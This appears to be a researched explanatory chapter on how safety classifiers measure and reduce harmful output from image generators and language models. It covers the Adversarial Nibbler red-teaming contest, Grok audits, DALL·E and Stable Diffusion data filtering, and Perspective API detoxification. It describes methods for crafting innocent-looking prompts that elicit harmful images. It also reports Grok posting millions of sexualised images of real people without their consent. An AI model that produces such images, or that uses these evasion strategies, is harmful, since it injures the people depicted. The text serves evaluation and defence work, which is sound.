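Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition to find prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images. In its first round in 2023, participants typed a prompt on a website and received up to 12 images from five generators, DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The images appeared in random order without the generators' names. Participants could revise the prompt as often as they liked. When they found a harmful image, they submitted it and answered questions about the type of harm, the group it targeted and the approach they had used. They also rewrote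 the prompt to describe the image openly.

Five professional raters then judged each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe. A bonus for variety discouraged the repetition that hampered FLIRT. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One participant contributed 566 of them, so the mix of harms partly reflects that person's interests.

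Participants and raters often disagreed about what was harmful. Participants marked 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters agreed on only 3 of them. The two groups were much closer on sexual images, where participants marked 821 and at least three raters confirmed 769. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds shape what they recognise as a stereotype, and the raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

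To test automated judges, Quaye and colleagues ran seven proprietary image classifiers and flagged an image if any of them put the probability of harm above 50%. An image counted as harmless if at least three raters called it safe, and as harmful otherwise. Overall, the classifiers had a recall of 86% and a precision of 94%, but recall depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm, according to at least two raters | Images | Recall |
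|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 805 | 99.5% |
| Violence | 259 | 58.8% |
| Other | 96 | 32.5% |
| Hate | 12 | 30.0% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 23.5% |

The figure for violence is fairly reliable and means that the classifiers missed about 100 of 243 harmful images. The figure for hate is based on only ten harmful images, of which the classifiers caught three, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The figure for bias is based on 17 harmful images and excludes most of the images that participants had marked.

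The overall recall is high mainly because most of the harmful images were sexual. If developers stopped a generator from producing nudity and changed nothing else, the classifiers' recall on its remaining harmful images would fall well below 86%. The flagged rate would then overstate the improvement, even though no image had become harder to classify.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged only 40% of the images that the raters considered unsafe. Its focus on sexual content explains only some of this. The percentages imply that it flagged about 428 unsafe images, while the set contained about 795 unsafe sexual ones. Even if all the unsafe images it flagged were sexual, it missed nearly half of the sexual ones. The test may be somewhat unfair, since some of the generators already had safety filters, which could have removed the obvious cases before participants saw them.

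Scoring the prompts instead of the images would have worked far worse. A separate set of five text classifiers flagged about 31% of the prompts that raters considered unsafe. Among prompts that the raters considered safe and the text classifiers did not flag, the raters judged 64.1% of the resulting images unsafe. People had selected these pairs because the prompt looked innocent and the image did not, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Still, the result shows that a harmless prompt is poor evidence of a harmless image. Quaye and colleagues advise developers who test a generator on these prompts to have people evaluate at least some of the images, and otherwise to use several different classifiers.

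### Seed2Harvest: one set of images, three rankings

Different classifiers can give different answers, as the follow-up to Adversarial Nibbler shows. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Seed2Harvest, a method meant to combine human ingenuity with the scale of automation. It started with 1,000 prompts from the competition, 250 for each of four types of harm. Four language models rewrote each prompt using seven general strategies identified in the participants' work. For each strategy, a clustering step reduced 20 candidates to the four most dissimilar. This gave 27,650 new prompts, and five generators each made one image per prompt, producing more than 138,000 images.

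The table compares this expanded set with the original prompts and two simpler automated sets. The language models generated one of the simpler sets from original prompts alone and the other from strategies alone. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier flagged, with the set's rank in brackets.

| Prompt set | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion checker | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, written by people | 41.1 (2) | 15.4 (2) | 18.4 (1) |
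| Original prompt, no strategy | 40.0 (3) | 3.0 (3) | 16.7 (2) |
| Strategy, no original prompt | 51.4 (1) | 1.5 (4) | 12.5 (3) |
| Expanded set, with both | 30.8 (4) | 36.3 (1) | 11.7 (4) |

The expanded set ranks first with the Stable Diffusion checker but last with the other two classifiers. The set made from strategies alone ranks first with NudeNet and last with the checker. A team with only one of these classifiers could therefore reach a different conclusion about which prompts expose the most failures, depending on which one it used. Averaging the three rates doesn't solve the problem. The expanded set would come out slightly ahead, at 26.3% against 25.0% for the original, but only because of its high rate with the checker.

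Q16's different ranking makes sense because it doesn't cover sexual content. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker both look for sexual content, so their disagreement is harder to explain. For at least 49.8% of the images in the strategy-only set, NudeNet must have flagged the image and the checker must have passed it. Either NudeNet raised a very large number of false alarms or the checker missed most of the nudity. Both are plausible, because NudeNet flagged half of the harmless pictures in Panchal and colleagues' test and the checker missed a lot in Adversarial Nibbler. Human labels for a few hundred of the disputed images would probably show which explanation is right.

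The results by type of harm are also odd. In the expanded set, the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 39.6% of the images derived from sexual prompts and 40.7% of those from prompts about bias. NudeNet's rates were 35.6% and 31.1%. These flags may be correct, because the labels describe the original prompt and a rewritten prompt can lead to a different harm. But a developer who grouped failures by these labels could easily mistake a nudity problem for a bias problem. Q16's rates were closer to what one would expect, at 20.5% for prompts about violence and 6.2% for sexual prompts.

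Quaye and colleagues describe the expanded set's success rates as comparable to the original's and more consistent across classifiers than those of the simpler automated sets. But for the original prompts, they scored the images that participants had already picked out as harmful, whereas for the other sets they scored every image. This strongly favors the original set, so the expanded set may be much better at exposing failures than the table suggests. The original set's low rates also suggest that the classifiers have low recall, since people had submitted all of those images as harmful and none of the three classifiers flagged even half of them.

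The expanded set's clearest advantage is its geographic range. It mentions 535 different places, compared with 58 in the original, but it also has about 28 times as many prompts.

### The outside audits of Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok, developed by X's owner, xAI, posted the results publicly. Outsiders could therefore collect what ordinary users had requested and received, which gave them a rare chance to diagnose a deployed generator. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

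Three groups used automated judges to estimate how many of the images were sexualised. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first results on 5 January. Conger and colleagues did their own analysis for the *New York Times*, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), another non-profit, published one on 22 January.

| | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
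|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Period | 25 December – 1 January | 1–7 January | 29 December – 8 January |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small vision-language model, five questions about each image: whether it showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether the person wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini, and whether a public figure appeared. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, and they confirmed the main percentages. A sample of that size can confirm a rate of 53% only to within about ten points either way, but that is enough to show that the problem was large. Bouchaud made no claim about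 images outside the collection.

Conger and colleagues used one model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Their article links to Grounding DINO, which locates objects in images, and to OpenAI's moderation service. They reviewed a selection by hand and called their estimate conservative.

CCDH classified a random sample of images with AI assistance. It counted an image as sexualised if someone was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, in which 12,995 of 20,000 images were sexualised. CCDH's estimate of three million comes from applying that share to the about 4.6 million images posted in the period.

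Much of the gap between the three figures probably comes from their definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so images of women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the total, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found for women a few days later. CCDH also counted men and children, and included sexual poses.

The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more here because the images are so rare. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have added about 20 images to the count, unless someone checked each one. For sexualised images in general, sampling error is less than one percentage point, and moderate classifier errors would not change the conclusion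 that there were millions.

Bouchaud used Gemini to address the same question. Gemini judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud looked through these and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. This review removed false alarms, but it could not find any children whom Gemini had judged to be adults. The sample also contained Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, which none of the five questions would have identified directly.

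None of these classifiers could detect whether the person in a picture had agreed to it, because a woman's own edit of her holiday photo can look identical to a stranger's edit. The best evidence about consent came from the surrounding posts. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Not all of them requested images, but the pattern fits the many complaints from people whose photos strangers had altered.

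X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users on 8 or 9 January. In mid-January, it announced that it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) is the closest to a repeat of the earlier measurement after the restrictions began. It found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The brief does not give the size of the January sample or report a new manual check.

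A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, but its cause is less clear. Paying users made 22% of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards, so the requests may have changed along with the safeguards. The measurement also came before or around the time of X's second announcement, so it may not show the full effect of that change.

Some of the improvement could also reflect a shift to images just outside the category being measured. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A one-piece swimsuit would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition, but Gemini might not have classified it as minimal attire. The analyses by CCDH and the *New York Times* ended on or before 8 January, so they cannot show whether their broader measures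 fell as much.

Reuters tested Grok with two batches of prompts. In the second, 29 of 43 prompts produced sexualised images, a lower rate than in the first. Reuters could not determine whether changes to the model, changes in policy or chance explained the difference. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

The restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could generate images in private. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and was far more explicit than what Grok had posted on X. The conversations were not a random sample of private use, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such images were, but they do show that the fall on X did not reflect what Grok produced elsewhere.

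## Filtering the training data of DALL·E 2 and repairing the side effects

Filtering the training data, unlike the restrictions on Grok, is meant to stop a generator from learning to make harmful images. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, its 2022 text-to-image model, and found that the filter also made a test model less likely to depict women.

### Training the filters

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its own classifiers to filter graphic violence and sexual content out of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. For each category, OpenAI started with a written specification and a few hundred positive and negative examples.

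The method came from DALL·E 2's predecessor, and *GLIDE* (2021) describes how researchers used it to build that model's violence filter. They used CLIP to find images matching words such as "weapon", labelled a few hundred of them, and trained a simple classifier on the images' embeddings. They labelled more images near the boundary between the two classes, retrained the classifier, and repeated this several times. Finally, they set the threshold so that the classifier missed less than 1% of the harmful images. In a separate batch of 1,024 images, they found no harmful images that the classifier had missed. But even if that batch was a random sample, up to 0.3% of the dataset (nearly 300,000 images in every 100 million) could still have been violent images that the filter missed.

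For DALL·E 2, OpenAI chose new images to label in two ways. The first was meant to reduce false alarms. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch nearly all the harmful images it knew of, which also flagged many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier's next version could learn to pass similar images, and the labellers saw less disturbing material. This step could not reveal harmful images that the classifier had missed.

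OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the rest to find harmful images that the classifier tended to miss. A program then searched the unlabelled data for similar images, and people labelled those too.

Such a search starts from harmful images that people have already labelled, so it is unlikely to find a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. GLIDE's filter for hate symbols had a similar weakness. The researchers trained it on only two symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and expected others to remain in the data.

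OpenAI set the final threshold to favour recall over precision. It reasoned that it could always teach a model more by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), but that making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it. OpenAI did not publish rates for the two models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

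### Fewer images of women

For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more women. The classifiers may also be biased, as audits later found with other image classifiers. A better classifier would solve only the second problem. To measure how much each cause contributes, developers could label a sample of the removed images as harmful or harmless and compare the share of women in each group.

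OpenAI measured how filtering changed the dataset by counting words in the captions before and after. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. The classifiers used only the images, so the captions provided a partly independent check.

These shifts are too small to explain the CEO result by themselves. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined uses afterwards. The filters may have removed more women from business pictures in particular, or the generator may have exaggerated the imbalance in its data. The second explanation has some support, since the GLIDE paper found that classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making pictures follow the prompt more closely, amplified its model's biases.

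### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI wanted to restore the original proportions without putting the harmful images back. Each image has a loss, which measures the model's prediction error on that image, and training reduces the average loss. Multiplying an image's loss by 2 has about the same effect as including that image twice.

OpenAI calculated the weights much as Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, had done. Let u(x) be the probability of drawing image x from the unfiltered data, and f(x) the probability of drawing it from the filtered data. The average loss on the unfiltered data is then:

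sum of u(x) × loss(x) = sum of f(x) × [u(x) / f(x)] × loss(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the filtered data, with each image weighted by u(x) / f(x). Training with these weights imitates training on the unfiltered data. The equation holds only for images that can appear in both datasets, so weighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

Nobody knows u(x) and f(x) for individual images, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. OpenAI gave this classifier equal numbers of images from the two datasets and trained it to predict which dataset each image came from. By Bayes' rule, the ideal predictions are:

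P(unfiltered | x) = u(x) / [u(x) + f(x)]

P(filtered | x) = f(x) / [u(x) + f(x)]

Dividing the first by the second gives the weight, u(x) / f(x). For example, if the classifier assigns "unfiltered" a probability of 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The calculation below starts with 400 of each.

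| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 400 | 400 |
| Images after filtering | 200 | 100 |
| Share of unfiltered data | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of filtered data | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| P(unfiltered), from the second classifier | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Images × weight | 150 | 150 |

Each remaining dog now counts twice as much as each remaining cat, and the two groups are equal again.

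The method works only if the second classifier is fairly crude. In the example, it distinguishes only cats from dogs. A more powerful classifier might learn exactly which images the filter removes. Each of the 300 remaining images has a 1 in 800 chance of being drawn from the unfiltered data and a 1 in 300 chance of being drawn from the filtered data, so every one would get the same weight, 0.375, and cats would still outnumber dogs by two to one. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but was unlikely to reproduce the filter.

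Choi and colleagues add that the weights are of little use unless the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Errors matter most at high probabilities, where 0.90 gives a weight of 9 and 0.95 gives a weight of 19. Large weights can also make training noisier, because a few images dominate some of the updates.

OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered model with the new image weights. The model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. After OpenAI weighted each caption by its image's weight, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. Most of the other keywords it checked also moved closer to their original frequency. These figures describe the training data, not the generated images, and OpenAI calls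 them only a proxy for bias.

The repair brings back the original dataset's biases, including its surplus of male CEOs. Choi and colleagues more ambitiously tried to make a large biased dataset resemble a small one collected to be representative. Reweighting also cannot restore lost variety. If a filter removes most pictures of women on beaches, the remaining pictures of women will count for more, but few of them will show beaches.

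The weights might undo part of the filtering. Sexual images that the filter missed probably resemble those it removed, so the second classifier may score them as typical of the unfiltered data, which would give them high weights. Developers can check for this by looking at the images with the highest weights.

### DALL·E 3 and sexualised images that nobody requested

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this provided more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

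Early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, sometimes when the user had not asked for it. Prompts about a person enjoying a picnic in the park or two men chasing a woman could lead to suggestive pictures. The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women.

OpenAI built a classifier for such "racy" images and applied it to every output. Like several classifiers in UnsafeBench, it adds a small scoring model to CLIP. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training images according to whether a text classifier had flagged the prompt, but unsafe prompts often led to safe pictures, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI then checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a threshold for scores from a Microsoft image classifier, and used those scores to relabel the images.

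The new classifier also tended to miss pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To correct this, OpenAI made training examples by covering a fifth of a harmless picture with a racy one. It also pasted harmless pictures into other harmless pictures, so that the classifier would not just learn to detect pasting. In use, the system scored three overlapping or adjacent crops of each picture and kept the highest score.

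The table shows the effect of each step on three test sets. The last set contains 64 racy pictures, many with small offensive areas.

| Version of the classifier (%) | False-alarm rate, general set | Recall, "alpha" set | Recall, 64 difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.3 | 73.5 | 1.6 |
| Better training settings | 16.9 | 83.0 | 10.9 |
| + labels cleaned with Microsoft's classifier | 9.6 | 89.8 | 37.5 |
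| + more cleaned data | 10.6 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| + pasted pictures | 10.4 | 92.5 | 64.1 |
| + three crops | 10.4 | 93.9 | 78.1 |

The final version caught 50 of the 64 difficult pictures, while the baseline caught one. On the general set, the false-alarm rate fell by more than half, while recall fell only slightly, from 88.9% to 88.1%. Of all the steps, cleaning the labels produced the largest fall in false alarms and the largest gain in recall on the difficult pictures.

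OpenAI also used this classifier to change how DALL·E 3 generates pictures. When the classifier flags an image, the system runs the prompt again with classifier guidance, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At each denoising step, this technique calculates which small changes to the unfinished picture would lower the classifier's score and applies them.

OpenAI tested the released system on prompts it had designed to provoke unrequested or borderline racy images, and the share that produced such images had fallen to 0.7%. The system card gives no earlier figure. Other safeguards had also changed, so it is unclear how much guidance contributed.

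The 0.7% figure may also undercount the remaining racy images. OpenAI's evaluations relied on output classifiers, and if the same classifier both guided and evaluated the images, the figure excludes any racy image that guidance altered just enough to pass. GLIDE's researchers saw a similar problem when they guided their generator with CLIP. This raised CLIP scores far more than classifier-free guidance did, but human raters thought that images made with classifier-free guidance matched the captions better. The researchers suspected that guidance was finding images to which CLIP wrongly gave high scores. DALL·E 3 is less exposed to this problem because it uses guidance only after the classifier has flagged a first attempt. Still, a classifier or human rater that had no part in the guidance would give a more trustworthy figure.

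By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted the instructions that ChatGPT follows when it rewrites users' prompts. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that women appeared in 73% of DALL·E's pictures of "a pilot", although they make up 5.8% of pilots. Data filtering, reweighting and prompt rewriting may all affect this figure, so we can't tell from it whether the repair to the training data worked.

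### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2 more strictly and did not report any reweighting. It used images from LAION-5B and removed those that LAION's NSFW Detector scored above 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1, a threshold that Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls conservative. LAION suggested a threshold of 0.5, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023).

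LAION reported that its classifier was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 labelled images. Accuracy can mislead when harmful images are rare. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the classifier tagged about 3% of the collection, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be about 97% accurate on a random sample. The paper also warns developers not to rely on the tags to create a truly safe dataset.

The strict threshold removed many harmless pictures of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

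Some users also accused the company of censorship. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, replied that an open model should not be able to depict both children and sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Users complained too that the model no longer imitated certain artists, but Mostaque attributed this to a new text encoder, the component that converts the prompt into numbers.

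Within weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists 55,000 further training steps with the old threshold and then 155,000 with a threshold of 0.98, which removed only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI said that the filter still removed adult content and produced fewer false positives, but the higher threshold must also have let more sexual images through.

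The less strictly filtered data accounted for only about 8% of the model's training steps, yet Stability AI reported much better pictures of people. This supports OpenAI's view that developers can add material back later. But Stability AI published the model's parameters, so anyone could add sexual images in the same way, as Mostaque pointed out.

Version 2.1 still produced a good deal of nudity, though less than version 1.4. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) ran both on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection that tends to elicit inappropriate images. NudeNet detected 295 exposed female breasts in images from version 1.4 and 154 in those from version 2.1. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) counted all explicit content and found a similar drop, from 376 detections to 197. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the text encoder, so the filter may not explain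 the whole drop.

For 1,000 pictures of "a naked person", the number of exposed female breasts fell from 1,389 to 685, while the number of exposed male chests rose from 8 to 110. The filter may have shifted the model's output from naked women towards naked men, but *Selective Amnesia* notes that NudeNet often misidentifies gender.

### Controlled tests of data filtering

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, removed most of these uncertainties by training the same image generator on datasets that differed only in their composition. They used about 8 million AI-generated images, of which the guard model LlavaGuard classed 1.2% as unsafe. They removed all the unsafe images from one version of the dataset and duplicated them in two others to raise their share. Each trained model then generated images for 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 hostile ones.

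| Unsafe share of training images | 0% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of generated images | 16.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 26.4% |

Removing every flagged image from the original dataset reduced unsafe outputs by about a fifth. The entire reduction came from the hostile prompts. On safe prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, so testing only those prompts would have missed the effect of filtering.

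The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of only 1 million, the unsafe share of outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Developers with large datasets therefore need a filter that removes a certain fraction of the harmful images, however many that is.

Harmful training images that the filter missed explain little of the unsafe output that remained after filtering. Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that four different classifiers had all passed, discarding 14.7% of the data. The rate of unsafe outputs was still 13.6%. They conclude that the generator can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful picture. Replacing the text encoder with one designed for safety reduced the rate to 9.6%. Some of the remaining outputs counted as unsafe may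 be false alarms, since hostile prompts tend to produce borderline pictures.

Filtering did not measurably worsen results on standard tests of image quality and of how well pictures matched their captions. This doesn't contradict the experience with Stable Diffusion 2, because that model's filter was far more aggressive. These tests also don't measure how many women a generator depicts, so they could easily miss the side effect that OpenAI found.

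Later training can undo the benefit of filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues took the model trained without unsafe images and fine-tuned it on a small set of entirely safe photographs, its rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points, about twice the reduction that filtering had achieved. Cretu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data offer limited protection for models whose parameters are secret and none for those whose parameters are public, and that they make the models less general.

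Filtering has held up better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biology that could be misused from a model's training data. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and it resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the dangerous knowledge. The difference may be because such knowledge consists of many separate facts that a model must relearn one by one, whereas an image generator that can already draw people needs to learn much less to draw them naked.

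## Lowering toxicity scores in language models with the Perspective API

Before guard models existed, researchers trying to make language models less abusive usually measured progress with the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built this safety classifier with another Google team and released it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. The classifier ran only on Google's servers. Users sent it a text and received scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threats, insults and profanity.

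Jigsaw defined a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, note that the people who labelled the training data used a looser standard that required only rudeness or the likely effect, not both. The classifier also judged each text without its context, so an insult scored the same whether someone used it in anger or quoted it to object.

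Researchers often read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were accurate there, Bayes' rule gives the odds for text with a different share of toxic material:

odds of toxicity = score / (1 − score) × toxic share / non-toxic share

If 2% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has odds of about 0.18 (9 × 2/98) of being toxic, or a probability of about 16%.

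### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, turned the API into a benchmark for language models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half became a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts scored above 0.5 and counted as toxic. A model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the API scored them all. The benchmark has two main measures:

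expected maximum toxicity = average, over prompts, of the highest of the 25 scores

toxicity probability = share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more

On non-toxic prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. Both figures are based on the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt. If every continuation had the same chance of scoring at least 0.5, a 2.6% chance would produce the 48%.

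Taking the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations also makes false alarms more likely. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations will flag at least one in a harmless set of 25 about 22% of the time. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with the API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for web documents.

### Three ways to lower the score

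In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested how far developers could lower these toxicity scores and whether people would notice the difference. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data, C4, by removing every document that the API scored above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that they considered advisable for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or higher, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed was text that the API rated as unlikely to be toxic.

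Another repair filtered the model's outputs with a second classifier, based on the language model BERT, which scored each continuation. If the score was 0.01 or higher, the model generated another continuation, up to four in total. If none scored below 0.01, the program returned the one with the lowest score.

The last method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), steers the model as it generates text. A small classifier predicts toxicity from the model's internal activations. Before each token, PPLM repeatedly adjusts the activations to lower the predicted toxicity, with a KL penalty to keep the next-token probabilities close to the original ones.

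| Version of the model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 44% | 87% |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.40 | 28% | 63% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.33 | 17% | 41% |
| Steering | 0.37 | 25% | 76% |
| Output filter | 0.25 | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest data filter, output filter and steering | 0.18 | 1% | 8% |

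The output filter was the most effective single repair. Welbl and colleagues used a separate BERT classifier for it, so that the API would not score outputs it had helped to select. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a public collection that Jigsaw also used for a competition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that labels in toxicity datasets are usually derived from the same scheme as Perspective's training data, so the two classifiers probably shared many errors, and human raters were a more independent check.

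### Human ratings after the repairs

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model version. High scores had become rare, so they included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. The raters followed instructions adapted from those Jigsaw had given its own labellers, so disagreements between the raters and the API are unlikely to come from different definitions of toxicity. However, the raters also often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement).

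The repairs reduced toxicity. Model versions with lower average API scores generally also had lower average toxicity ratings from people, so the drop in scores was not just an artefact of the classifier.

The high scores that remained after a repair were much less reliable. Among continuations that the API scored above 0.75, people judged a much smaller share to be toxic than before the repair, and this share fell further as the repairs became stronger. After the strongest repairs, most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. The evidence is weakest for the combination of all three repairs, which left only three texts in the highest score range.

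Many of the suspect texts mentioned a minority. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the standard model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. After the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring ones. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

Precision would have fallen even if the classifier's error rates had stayed the same. The repairs removed much of the truly toxic text, so harmless text that the API misclassified made up a larger share of what it flagged. For example, if a repair reduces the toxic share of outputs from 2% to 0.2%, then by the formula above, the probability that an output scoring 0.9 is toxic falls from 16% to about 2%. The drop in precision could therefore have happened without the model learning to exploit the API.

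This makes further optimisation risky. When most of the flagged outputs are harmless, the easiest way to lower the score may be to stop the model from mentioning gay people. Welbl and colleagues could not tell whether lowering the score further would reduce toxicity or only worsen such side effects.

### The cost in language-model loss

A model's loss on a text is the average of −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

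The strictest data filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones, increasing perplexity by about 19% and 150%, respectively. Overall, the filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. But raters found its continuations nearly as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as without the filter.

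Filtering raised the loss more for text about some groups than others, and not only where the model was already weak. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but after filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about people of different ethnic backgrounds, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans, but suffered the largest increase.

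Filtering also affected dialects differently. The standard model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and 4.77 on tweets in "White-aligned English". Filtering widened this gap. The API scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

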